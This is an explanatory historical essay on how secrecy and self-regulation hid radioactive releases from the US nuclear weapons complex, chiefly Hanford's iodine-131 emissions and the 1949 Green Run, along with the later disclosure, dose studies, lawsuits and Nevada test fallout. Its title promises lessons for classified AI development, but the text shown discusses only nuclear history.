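# Concealed health and environmental failures in the secret US nuclear weapons complex, and what they suggest about classified AI development

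## How the weapons complex was run and kept secret

The US nuclear weapons complex is the network of plants, laboratories and test sites that made and tested American nuclear weapons. The government owned nearly all of it, and private companies and universities ran most of it under contract. It began in the Second World War as the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build an atomic bomb. From 1943 until the late 1980s its sites released radioactive and toxic material into air, water and soil, exposing workers and neighbours, and the officials in charge kept much of this from them. It is harder to say how much of the harm came from the secrecy, because the plants also worked in haste, understood some hazards poorly and had almost no outside oversight. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, some of which American companies and agencies develop or test in secret.

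On 1 January 1947, the Army handed the complex to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency led by five commissioners. The armed services kept some influence through a Military Liaison Committee, which, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness*, helped set the number and type of weapons they needed. A short-lived successor replaced the AEC in January 1975, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has run the complex since 1977.

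### What each site made

A fission bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most of the complex existed to produce one or the other. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, huge plants separated out the rare lighter isotope, uranium-235.

Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington state, made plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature. Neutrons in a reactor turned some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239. Workers then moved the spent fuel to a separation plant, dissolved it in acid and extracted the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel also released the radioactive by-products of fission. Most of them stayed in the liquid as waste, but iodine bubbled out as a gas and went up the stack. The Savannah River plant in South Carolina also began making plutonium in the 1950s.

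Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped the metal into bomb cores. Scientists designed the weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico and, from 1952, at a second laboratory in Livermore, California. The AEC tested many of them in the Nevada desert from 1951.

### From wartime secrecy to Restricted Data

Secrecy in nuclear research started with physicists. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues to hold back their work on uranium fission, and by the summer of 1940 a committee of scientists was screening such papers before journals printed them. In *Security Classification of Information*, the classification specialist Arvin Quist also traces compartmentation, the practice of telling each person only what his task requires, to scientists. The civilian administrators of early war research adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed services that academics could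 keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced it unusually strictly.

Such a rule can affect safety, because workers who do not know what a material is may not know its dangers. The usual example comes from Y-12, the final enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Too much enriched uranium in one vessel of solution can start a chain reaction by itself, which engineers call a criticality accident. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the Y-12 staff learned of this danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. Quist doubts this. An informant told him in 1988 that the staff already knew of the danger and had designed the equipment for it, and that later measurements showed the original design was safe. The visitor did persuade them to add a larger margin. On this account, the episode is weak evidence that compartmentation nearly caused a disaster.

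Groves may have wanted secrecy to keep other officials out of his command, as well as to guard against spies. Quist sees a hint of this in a remark that Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled making in 1950, that a project of this kind depended on "the degree of secrecy that is essential to avoid interference".

The secrecy was never total. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army released the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the project. Groves, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others had first checked it for anything useful to a bomb-maker, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*. Readers could learn what Hanford and Oak Ridge were for, but not what came out of their stacks and drains.

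Congress made much of the wartime regime permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a legal category, Restricted Data, for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Presidents govern most military and diplomatic secrets by executive order, and under those orders information is classified only when an official decides it should be. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data, however, is secret from the moment it exists ("born classified"), and the government decides only whether to release it later.

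The category also covers information that private citizens produce on their own. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against another magazine, *The Progressive*, over a similar article. It dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

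At first, the AEC could publish Restricted Data only after determining that this would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", which the 1946 Act made the paramount aim. Quist reports that one of the AEC's directors of classification thought this was hard to conclude about any item, since almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. Congress wanted industry to build power reactors, so it relaxed the test to "undue risk" in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It also required the AEC to keep its secrets under continuous review. Restricted Data was still born classified, and Congress added weapon design to its definition by name.

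None of this language is about pollution, but the waste from a plutonium plant depends on how much fuel it processes, so a foreign analyst with good waste figures might be able to estimate the plant's plutonium output. This worry was reasonable, since by 1949 the US Air Force hoped to estimate Soviet production from the gases that Soviet plants gave off. An official who withheld release figures could therefore often give a security reason, whether or not that was the main reason.

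In November 1945, a committee of leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and chaired by the physical chemist Richard Tolman, warned Groves about the long-term effects of secrecy. It advised that close control of information made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country disastrously over perhaps twenty. Later evidence supports part of this warning. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in January 1994, found that officials gave too little thought to when secrets would stop being sensitive, and information "born secret" often stayed secret.

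### Who checked the plants

The agency that produced the weapons also wrote and enforced its own safety rules, an arrangement usually called self-regulation. This was an improvement on the war years, when the plants had operated largely on their own. The AEC reviewed the plants' safety practices soon after it took over in 1947, and its advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer acceptable. The AEC sometimes tightened its standards, but no outside body could make it do so or easily find out whether a plant was meeting them. The AEC and its contractors also held the data on releases and on workers' exposures and health, and independent scientists could not study illness in the plants or nearby towns without those data.

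By the 1970s critics were complaining that the AEC both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress agreed, and in 1974 it split the agency and gave the regulation of commercial reactors to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants went to the other half, which continued to regulate itself. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the plants until 1988. Even after that, DOE wrote in the Federal Register (1995) that it "currently self-regulates many aspects of nuclear safety". GAO, Congress's auditor, had long objected, and its *Department of Energy* (1998) describes a department that still relied on its own staff to keep its facilities safe.

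The companies that ran the plants carried little of the financial risk. The chemical firm Du Pont built Hanford and operated it during the war for a fee of one dollar above its costs, and General Electric took over afterwards. The government reimbursed such contractors for their expenses and generally bore the losses and legal claims that arose from the work. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 expressly authorized the AEC to indemnify them against public liability for a nuclear accident. This was reasonable in that insurers had no experience from which to price an accident at a secret plant with a new technology, and few firms would have accepted the work uninsured. But it also gave the companies less reason to spend money on preventing harm, since they would generally not have to pay for it.

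Indemnity also gave the AEC a financial interest in what injured people could find out. In the late 1940s its Insurance Branch read medical research papers before release. In February 1948 the branch said that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", though it could not say that publication would unjustifiably hurt the AEC. The Advisory Committee found evidence of such reviews as late as April 1949.

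That left Congress, which gave the job to one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. On paper it was a formidable overseer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written in 2004 when some reformers wanted to copy the committee for intelligence work, it had sole jurisdiction over atomic energy bills and access to Restricted Data that other committees could not see, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Senator Stuart Symington, who had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where they were only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

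The committee was a weak check on safety because its members believed in nuclear power and worked to expand it. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, saw this "positive sense of mission" as its essence. From late 1949 the members urged a willing but cautious AEC to go faster. They usually defended the agency against other critics in Congress, and Symington was shocked at how close the two had become. The committee and the agency did fight, especially in the 1950s, when the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, kept information from the committee, but mostly over who should make policy. Because the committee guarded its access to secrets, sceptical members of Congress outside it had little information. Congress abolished the committee in August 1977, after public-interest groups had come to see it as a promoter of the industry.

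### Kinds of secrecy

Much of what the public did not know about the complex was never classified. The Advisory Committee distinguished three kinds of information: what officials hid through the formal classification system, what they withheld informally, and what nobody set out to hide but citizens could not in practice get, such as findings in obscure technical reports. Informal withholding could be as simple as a request. The committee records that in 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general sent out unclassified conclusions on the effects of whole-body radiation and asked the recipients not to give them "general publicity". Informal withholding could also involve cover stories and outright denials.

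Early Cold War classification rules let officials keep information secret to protect the government's "prestige" as well as its security. In September 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed classifying as confidential all documents giving information on "known medical or public health hazards". President Truman's executive order of 1951 restricted classification stamps to matters of national security, but it did not change secrecy under statutes such as the Atomic Energy Act. The Advisory Committee found that after the order, officials continued to withhold information informally for public relations reasons.

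Writing about deliberate releases of radiation, the Advisory Committee pointed out that officials may keep secret the fact that they are exposing people to a risk, the purpose of the activity, or the technical means. A good reason for one kind of secrecy may not justify the others. The Committee gave the example of bomb tests, where the bomb's design and many of the tests' aims were secret, but the public often had notice that something hazardous was going on. People who know of a risk can stay indoors, change what they eat, leave, or argue against the activity beforehand, so hiding the risk from them can add to the danger. These kinds of secrecy cannot always be separated, since a warning on a particular day also tells a foreign government that something happened that day. The Committee accepted that national security could sometimes justify keeping even a release secret.

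### Curies, rads and the milk pathway

Plants reported the radioactivity they released from stacks or into rivers in curies. One curie is 37 billion atoms decaying every second. The rad measures dose, the energy that radiation leaves in the body. One rad is 0.01 joule per kilogram of tissue, or 0.01 gray in modern units. Workers' records often use the rem, which adjusts the dose for how damaging the type of radiation is. For beta and gamma rays, which iodine-131 emits, the NRC's *Measuring Radiation* treats one rad as one rem.

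Curies released can't be converted into rads at a fixed rate, because the dose people receive depends on where the material goes. A thousand curies can expose far more people by settling on a dairy farm than by drifting over empty desert. The plants measured releases far more often than anyone measured doses in the people living downwind, so later researchers have had to estimate those doses using release records, weather, eating habits and models, a method called dose reconstruction.

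The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay. Iodine-131, a by-product of fission in both reactors and bombs, has a half-life of about eight days, so the fraction left after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/8). A quarter remains after 16 days, and about a thousandth after 80 days. A plant that lets its spent fuel stand for three months before dissolving it will therefore release very little iodine, but it will have to wait those three months for the plutonium.

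Iodine-131 that escapes can reach people through milk. It drifts with the wind and settles on pasture. A cow grazes over a wide area every day, so she accumulates iodine that was thinly spread, and some of it passes into her milk within a day or so. People drink fresh milk while much of the iodine is still radioactive. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make its hormones and absorbs the radioactive and ordinary kinds alike. Children get the highest doses because they drink a lot of milk and have small thyroids. A one-year-old's thyroid weighs roughly 2 grams, compared with about 20 for an adult's. Since a dose is energy divided by mass, the same quantity of iodine-131 in the gland gives the infant around ten times as many rads.

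According to the Advisory Committee, the scientists responsible for radiation safety at Hanford did not yet know at the end of 1949 that milk was the main route by which iodine reached people. They knew that iodine was the most pressing hazard from their stacks and had been working to reduce it. Shortly afterwards, they came to understand that contaminated pasture led to contaminated milk and meat.

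## Hanford: iodine releases, the Green Run and the Columbia River

### Routine releases

Hanford released most of its iodine-131 in its first three years. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *What We Now Know*, its chapter on deliberate releases, puts the amount at nearly 685,000 curies from 1944 to 1947. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* puts the total from 1944 to 1972 at 739,000 curies, so Hanford released only about 54,000 curies after 1947.

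Hanford released so much iodine mainly because the Army urgently wanted plutonium, and operators dissolved the spent fuel before more of the iodine had decayed. Carl Gamertsfelder, who helped set up radiation protection at Hanford, recalled in the Department of Energy oral history *Health Physicist Carl C. Gamertsfelder, Ph.D* that the first batch had cooled for about 35 days. When his group found out how much iodine was going up the stack, its head, Herbert Parker, began lobbying for longer cooling. The plant extended cooling to 45 days, then 50, and finally 80 or 90. Gamertsfelder never learned who argued against Parker, because the meetings were above his level.

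Parker had some independence. He had insisted on not working for anyone whose job was to produce plutonium, and his group ended up in Du Pont's Medical Division. His staff also had clearances for the whole site, whereas security rules kept reactor workers ignorant of the work in the separation plants. Bad news could still fail to reach the Army. Parker reported each week to the plant manager, and an assistant condensed the reports into a letter to the Army, which Gamertsfelder joked always came to "Everything's fine this week, and next week it will be better."

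Parker's group had two other ways to reduce the contamination. Phil Church, a meteorologist from the University of Washington, had released smoke near the separation plants and measured how much the air diluted it. His results let the group schedule the dissolving of fuel for hours when the wind would carry the gases up and away. From 1948 the plants had filters and scrubbers, which removed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine.

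By 1949 daily emissions had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. Gamertsfelder's numbers roughly account for this drop. Cooling fuel for 90 days instead of 35 reduces its iodine by a factor of 2^(55/8.04), or about 115, and the scrubbers reduce what escapes by another factor of ten. (The National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* states that the early fuel had cooled for "only a few days", which would imply a much steeper fall.) The AEC wanted emissions lower still. In mid-1948 it set up a working group on stack gases, whose chairman held that, with the risks so uncertain, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present".

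Secrecy kept people living near Hanford from hearing about the 685,000 curies or the thousandfold reduction. In 1948 the AEC drafted a public pamphlet on its radioactive wastes, and the Defense Department objected that describing Hanford's methods might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The AEC approved the pamphlet on 7 October 1949, without specific figures, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria".

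Hanford became much cleaner despite the secrecy and without any public pressure. But the improvement depended on Parker's persistence and the AEC's goodwill, and it came too late for the children who drank contaminated milk in 1945. Because the releases were secret, parents had no reason to ask a doctor to check the children's thyroids.

The improvement was not steady, either. *Exposure Pathways*, a federal comparison of iodine releases, shows a second peak in May 1951, when the plant had removed its filters. Another lapse involved ruthenium, a different fission product. John Healy, a chemical engineer in Parker's group, described it in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995). His colleagues were testing a stack monitor that switched to a coarser scale whenever the reading ran off the top of the chart, and the operators had wired it to their control room. One night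 in the 1950s, a scrubber ran dry. The operators saw the pen shoot up, drop back and settle about where it had started, assumed the recorder was faulty, and carried on. About 260 curies of ruthenium escaped.

### The Green Run

Eighteen days after the AEC approved its pamphlet, its representatives met with the Air Force and General Electric at Hanford and agreed to release a large amount of radioactive gas.

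The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Healy had found traces of it on an air filter on Rattlesnake Mountain, next to the plant. The Air Force planned to estimate Soviet plutonium production from the gases that the Soviet plants released, and it had already practised at American plants. Its airborne instruments detected the gases 15 miles or more downwind of Oak Ridge, but on three flights at Hanford in March 1949 they lost them within two miles because Hanford's emission controls worked so well. The planners therefore decided to do the Green Run without the controls. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), they also wanted to imitate Soviet operators, who they presumed would be less careful and would not wait for fuel to cool. The test got its name because fuel that has barely cooled is called "green".

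The timetable for the Green Run comes from reactor logs that outside scientists examined for the Technical Steering Panel of the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, in *Source Term Subcommittee*. Operators shut down Hanford's F Reactor at 3 a.m. on 16 November 1949 and pushed out the fuel the next day. On 1 December they loaded about 1,000 pieces of it, weighing two tons, into a clean dissolver. They stripped off the aluminium jackets early on 2 December and began dissolving the uranium at 8 p.m., with the scrubbers off. The fuel had cooled for 401 hours, or just under 17 days, instead of the normal 90 to 100 days.

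The effects of these two changes multiply. With a half-life of 8.04 days, cooling for 16 days instead of 90 leaves

2^(74/8.04) ≈ 590

times as much iodine-131 in the fuel. Without scrubbers, about ten times as much of it escapes. Each ton of fuel therefore gave off roughly 5,900 times as much iodine as it would have under Hanford's normal practice. If the Green Run released 8,000 curies, the same two tons processed in the usual way would have released between one and two.

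The plan required a temperature inversion to hold the gases at a low altitude but off the ground, a light or moderate wind from the west or southwest, and no rain, fog or low cloud. The gases also had to be well diluted before they reached the ground. Healy postponed the run because of the weather, then on the evening of 2 December accepted a forecast he thought reasonable. He worried that if he waited much longer, too much of the iodine would decay for the test to be useful.

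At first the wind blew north, over nearly empty country. At about two in the morning it died and then reversed, carrying the iodine down the river over Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. Healy called the Air Force lieutenant to ask him to send the plane up to see what was happening, but the lieutenant preferred to wait until morning. The plume stayed over the area for several days until a storm front moved it north-northeast, and rain brought some of it down on Walla Walla and Spokane.

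It is not certain who decided to go ahead in such weather. Two of the contractor's officials gave GAO different accounts. One said the contractor's people judged the weather acceptable, and the other said the AEC had not wanted to proceed but the Air Force overruled it. Healy said he made the decision himself, without pressure from the Air Force. His account deserves some weight because he accepts responsibility in it, though he was speaking 45 years later and warned his interviewers that his memory was fallible. His division, which was in charge of radiation safety at the plant, also had the formal authority to say when operators could dissolve fuel. The people who would normally have stopped such a release were therefore running it.

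### How much iodine escaped

The planners had predicted a release of about 4,000 curies of iodine, but Healy and a colleague, D. E. Jenne, put it at 7,780 curies in their classified 1950 report. Healy later explained part of the excess. He had planned on fuel that had cooled for 20 days, and learned only afterwards that the operators had loaded fuel cooled for 16. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.04 days, so four days' less cooling would increase the release by a factor of only about 1.4, which accounts for less than half of the excess.

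The 1950 figure was itself shaky. The device for sampling iodine in the stack gas caught about a hundredth of what Jenne and Healy expected. They threw out its results and worked instead from liquid that had collected in a sagging section of the sampling line. In 1992 Maurice Robkin, a nuclear engineer who sat on the Technical Steering Panel, tried another route. The 1950 report also had measurements of xenon-133, which leaves the fuel along with the iodine. Robkin found that Jenne and Healy had miscalibrated their xenon instrument, and corrected the total to about 16,000 curies. From the physics of fission he calculated that the fuel held 0.8 curies of iodine-131 for each curie of xenon, and he took 85 per cent of the iodine to have gone up the stack. This gives

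16,000 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 11,000 curies,

with an uncertainty of 3,000 either way.

After another document turned up, he lowered his estimate to about 9,000 curies, with a 95 per cent range of 3,600 to 14,400. All the published estimates fall within that range, so they do not really conflict, and the Advisory Committee's round figure of 8,000 is as good as any.

The Green Run was almost certainly Hanford's largest release in a single day, but it was only about 1 per cent of what the plant had released by 1947. GAO cites an estimate of more than 45,000 curies a month for 1945, and at that rate the Green Run equalled about five days of routine releases. It has attracted far more attention than the routine releases because it was deliberate, but anyone who lived downwind in both periods probably got most of their dose from the routine ones.

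### Contamination and second thoughts

In the days that followed, Hanford's staff found iodine on vegetation at up to 400 times the permitted level. They had set that limit for permanent contamination, to protect livestock, so the comparison makes a short-lived deposit look worse than it was. Decay alone would bring a reading of 400 times the limit down to the limit in about 70 days. Still, thyroids from local animals had up to about 80 times the permitted concentration, and GAO found that deposits in Richland, Walla Walla and Pendleton exceeded the level at which 1990 federal guidance would have had officials consider intercepting food. GAO found no sign that anyone at the time estimated the doses to the public.

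People at the plant noticed at once because they picked up iodine on their shoes and set off the radiation counters at the doors, but nobody told the people living outside the fence. The contamination badly disrupted work. "Every manager in the place was calling Herb Parker!" said Healy, who kept away from his office for two weeks.

In his report for December, Parker called the risk to personnel "negligible". He added that the contamination had come close enough to significant levels, and had differed enough from the forecasts, that his divisions "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". This is the clearest objection on record, and he made it after the event, in a classified internal report.

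There is little evidence that the Green Run produced useful intelligence. The aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away, but contaminated instruments spoiled many of the other measurements. The Advisory Committee found no mention of the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine environmental surveys and mentioned the Green Run only in a list of past uses of a particular instrument.

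Ignorance of the milk pathway also played a part, which limits how much can be blamed on secrecy. Healy thought the Green Run would never have taken place if he and Parker had known about the pathway. Had officials issued a public warning in December 1949, they would probably have told people to stay indoors, without mentioning milk. The Advisory Committee accepted that the test's purpose had to be secret, because the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures, and said it could not judge whether a general warning would have been possible.

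### What Hanford kept from its neighbours

During the war Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation of the Hanford camp. General Groves refused, saying that it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". His concern had some basis, since thousands of people leaving at once would have wondered why. But in the autumn of 1944 the staff realised that the graphite in the reactors was storing energy, and they could not rule out a sudden release and a major explosion. Parker promised to keep a car near the reactors at all times. He had two men for the job. One of them, Healy, wrote emergency plans in his remaining hours "while half-asleep".

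By 1946 Hanford's scientists wanted to know whether iodine was getting into farm animals. Karl Herde, a biologist at the plant, later said that two security agents took him round farms near the Yakima River, between Toppenish and Benton City, and introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be testing an instrument that could gauge an animal's "health and vigor" from the outside. Every farmer cooperated. When the farmer looked away, Herde held the probe over the animal's thyroid, and he passed on the high readings when nobody was watching. Herde explained that news of a regional iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", and that other radioactive substances might have had some significance for national defence.

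The disguise may have hurt Hanford as well. Hanford was measuring iodine in the thyroids of livestock three years before the Green Run, and by 1949 its biologists were also feeding iodine to sheep, yet nobody took the short further step of considering milk. Healy thought Parker's concern for the animals themselves had misled the group. An outside dairy scientist or vet might have thought of milk sooner, but had no access to the readings.

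Hanford's early reactors also contaminated the Columbia River. They drew cooling water from the river, passed it once through the core and put it back. Neutrons in the core made minerals in the water radioactive. Healy recalled that the amounts of radioactive material were about a hundred times what the designers had calculated, because films formed on the tubes and held material in the reactor for longer. The discharged water contained relatively little phosphorus-32, but the river is poor in phosphate and the fish took it up strongly.

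In 1954, with Hanford expanding, Parker warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the river to public fishing. He and others noted that a closure could substantially affect public relations, and there was also the usual concern that contamination figures would reveal the plant's plutonium output. The Advisory Committee found that, for both reasons, Hanford released no figures and gave no warning about the fish until many years later. Security was a good reason to withhold the figures, but a weaker reason to withhold advice to eat less fish, since that advice could have been given without any figures.

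The doses from the river seem to have been fairly low. Its radioactivity peaked in the mid-1960s, when eight reactors were discharging into it, but the Technical Steering Panel found that even then people got much smaller doses from the river than from the airborne iodine of 1944 to 1947. The early river measurements were few and poor, and the panel's researchers had to fill the gaps with a statistical model. Some American Indian tribes in the area were particularly concerned about the river, and the National Research Council committee urged the project to establish the dose clearly even if it proved low.

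### How the records came out

The first public accounts came from farmers. Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter at the *Spokesman-Review* in Spokane, had been writing about Hanford since the early 1980s, when the government was considering it as a national nuclear waste dump and restarting one of its old separation plants. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview*, recorded in 2019, she recalled a farmer named Tom Bailie telling her at a political fundraiser that the only thing Hanford had ever done to them was "kill a few sheep". Her editors were sceptical, so she looked for documents first, and found records of accidents that had affected the farms across the river. Bailie then drove her to meet his neighbours. One couple had kept a map marking every neighbour who had died of cancer or a heart attack.

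Her article appeared in July 1985. The map gave readers a reason to ask what Hanford had released, but it couldn't show that the plant had caused the deaths, because cancer and heart disease are common everywhere and nobody had counted the people who stayed well. Many of the records needed to find out what the plant had released were still classified. The newspaper, the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, D.C., and a Spokane citizens' group called the Hanford Education Action League all filed Freedom of Information Act requests. As Steele remembers it, the government argued in court that the papers might reveal the secret of the bomb. The requesters replied that they wanted only environmental monitoring reports.

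The Department of Energy released the documents, about 15,000 pages by Steele's account, in February 1986. At the press conference, the site manager, Michael Lawrence, said that operations had been safe since 1970. When reporters asked about the three decades before that, he said he would let the public decide. Steele and Tim Connor of the Hanford Education Action League began reading the records, starting with the 1940s. Connor found a 1949 monitoring report with a map of a huge plume of iodine.

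The government released most of the Green Run report in 1989, and the Air Force released more passages in 1991. According to the Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992), one of these mentioned "previous tests", which led the League to request a document on the flights over Oak Ridge and Hanford. The Air Force still withheld several passages, and some residents suspected that these concealed an experiment on people or a test of radiation as a weapon. GAO staff with the necessary clearances read the passages and reported in 1993 that they contained neither.

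Every stage of the disclosure followed a request from outside. The AEC and its successors could have decided at any time in nearly four decades that the Green Run was no longer sensitive, but they did so only after a newspaper and a citizens' group asked.

### Doses and disease

After the documents were released, the government commissioned a dose reconstruction. Battelle, the contractor that ran Hanford's research laboratory, did most of the work under the independent Technical Steering Panel. The Department of Energy paid at first, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took over later.

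The researchers used reactor records to calculate how much iodine was left in each batch of fuel when it was dissolved, based on the power at which the fuel had run and the hours since its removal from the reactor. They then calculated what fraction of the iodine had escaped. They did this for every hour from 1944 to 1949, because the wind changed so often that monthly averages were useless. They repeated the whole calculation 100 times with varying assumptions to measure the uncertainty. According to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*, iodine-131 accounted for more than 90 per cent of the total dose.

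The National Research Council committee reviewed four of the project's documents while the project was still under way. It judged the estimate of the releases "comprehensive and sound" but was less satisfied with the dose models. It found that some of their parameters were wrong by a factor of ten and that there was no plan to check the results against measured levels in soil, food and milk. It also noted that the researchers had accepted assumptions that tended to make the dose estimates too high.

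Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, reached the opposite conclusion in a report for the court hearing the residents' lawsuits. According to Steele, he argued that the project had underestimated the doses. The judge sealed the report, and Steele learned its contents only because a lawyer read it to her over the telephone. She also reported that government lawyers had attended some of the project's meetings with the litigation in mind. This was a poor way to win back the trust of people the government had already misled, though none of it shows that the dose estimates were wrong.

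Congress ordered a separate study of whether the iodine had made people ill. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle spent 13 years on the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, according to CancerNetwork's *Hanford I-131 Releases Did Not Increase Thyroid Cancer Risk*. They studied 3,440 people exposed in childhood or youth, and used the dose reconstruction to estimate the radiation dose to each person's thyroid between 1944 and 1957. They looked for thyroid cancer, benign lumps, underactive thyroids and abnormalities on ultrasound. If the iodine had caused these conditions, they should have been more common in people with higher doses.

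In announcing the final report of the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study (HTDS), CDC (2002) said that the risk of thyroid disease was about the same whatever the dose. CDC's *HTDS Guide* also describes the participants' rates of disease as generally consistent with those in other populations. This comparison is rougher, because some studies screen for thyroid disease more thoroughly than others.

Critics objected that the study was too weak to detect a real effect. Steele, citing a National Academy of Sciences review, said the researchers should have told people they couldn't answer the question, but instead told them to feel reassured. For cancer, at least, the numbers support her criticism. In 1995 the Advisory Committee estimated that Hanford's early releases would cause about 1.6 cases of thyroid cancer among 3,200 people. In a study of 3,440, one or two extra cases would be indistinguishable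 from those expected anyway. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the study might have missed it. Its result is good evidence against a large effect, if the dose estimates are about right, but weak evidence against a small one.

Steele also suggested that Pigford's criticism might explain the result, since underestimated doses would weaken the link with disease. But if every dose were too low by the same factor, people with high doses would still have had more disease than people with low ones, and each rad would have looked more dangerous than it is. Errors that varied from person to person could have hidden a link by mixing up the high-dose and low-dose groups. Such errors are likely when a person's dose depends on how much milk they drank as a child and which cow it came from.

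The Advisory Committee estimated that the Green Run alone would cause about 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 people, so it most likely killed nobody. The National Park Service says the test caused long-term health problems for many people downwind, which goes well beyond the evidence. Some people also drew this conclusion themselves. June Casey, who was a student in Walla Walla in December 1949, became exhausted and lost her hair that winter. When she read about the Green Run in 1988, she wondered whether it was the cause. The Advisory Committee thought that doses from environmental releases were generally too low to cause such immediate effects. But nobody had measured her dose, and secrecy had kept her from learning of the release for about four decades.

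The Advisory Committee had foreseen that people living near Hanford would not trust a reassuring result. Bailie had told the committee that every family along a "death mile" near his farm had thyroid trouble, handicapped children or cancer, and the committee doubted that he would believe any federally funded study, however good. Even if Hanford's iodine did little harm, this distrust kept its neighbours from being reassured.

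### The lawsuits

Residents began suing Hanford's former contractors around 1990. Under the old indemnity agreements, the government paid the companies' legal costs, which Steele put at about $80 million. This removed the usual pressure to settle, and she blamed it for much of the delay in resolving the suits.

The first judge, Alan McDonald, dismissed the claims of more than 2,000 plaintiffs in 1998, but an appeals court restored many of them. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers then discovered that McDonald had been buying land near Hanford and had certified that the land was free of radioactive contamination to get a federal loan for it. McDonald withdrew in 2003, denying any wrongdoing. His successor, William Nielsen, ruled that Hanford had been an ultrahazardous activity, so the plaintiffs had to prove that it had probably made them ill but not that it was dangerous.

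The plaintiffs found it very difficult to prove that radiation had caused their cancers. To show that radiation "more likely than not" caused a cancer, a plaintiff must establish a probability above one half. If a dose multiplies people's risk by *R*, the radiation caused (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cancers among those who received it, which is more than half only when *R* is greater than 2. If a dose raises the risk by 50 per cent, for example, the radiation caused a third of the cancers among the people who received it, and none of them can win on the statistics alone. The plaintiffs also had to rely on the official dose reconstruction in the test trials, because all but one of their lawyers had agreed to use it.

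Shannon Rhodes, one of the test plaintiffs, was born in Spokane in 1941, grew up on a farm in Colfax and had thyroid cancer. Her first jury could not agree, and a second jury found for the contractors the same year. Deborah Clark, born in the month of the Green Run, had thyroid cancer that had spread to her bones. In 2010 she asked for an early trial. The judge refused, saying it would be wrong to take her case out of order, and she died the next year.

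The litigation lasted about 25 years and ended in confidential settlements, which the government paid for. Most of the plaintiffs never had a trial.

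## Fallout from the Nevada tests and the people downwind

Between January 1951 and July 1962, the United States exploded 100 nuclear devices above ground at the Nevada Test Site, about 65 miles north of Las Vegas. Ortmeyer and Makhijani (1997) estimate in *Let Them Drink Milk* that the explosions released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, roughly 200 times as much as Hanford released from 1944 to 1972.

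The AEC could not have hidden the tests and did not try to. People in southern Utah, more than 100 miles away, could see the flashes, and in March 1953 the AEC invited some 600 observers to watch a test from seven miles away. But it withheld information about where the fallout had landed, how much there was, and what dose people had received.

In 1948 an Air Force meteorologist, Colonel B. G. Holzman, advised the planners to test on the East Coast, because winds over the United States blow mostly from the west. They chose Nevada largely because it was close to the weapons laboratories. It was also thinly populated and, unlike the Pacific test range, safe from the war in Korea. Seegmiller explains in *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders* that the AEC usually tested when the wind was blowing toward the east or north-east, to keep fallout away from Las Vegas and southern California. This spared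 the cities but repeatedly sent fallout over the same ranches and small towns.

### What the AEC told residents

The AEC promised in its press releases to test "with adequate assurances of safety". Its staff showed films in local schools and clubs, and gave some residents film badges, which darken when exposed to radiation. They did not always tell residents the results. Stranaham (1983), in *Downwind Deals*, describes Arthur Bruhn, a geology teacher in St George, Utah, who took his students to watch the explosions and wore a badge at his college. He never learned what it had recorded, and died of leukaemia at 47. Lewis Bowler, a rancher, also wore one. His widow first heard an estimate of his dose in a courtroom in 1982, 15 years after he died of melanoma. The estimate was 4.5 rem to the whole body and 31 rem to the skin. A whole-body dose of that size raises a person's lifetime risk of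 cancer by less than one percentage point, so fallout probably did not cause Bowler's cancer, but the AEC could have given him the figure while he was alive.

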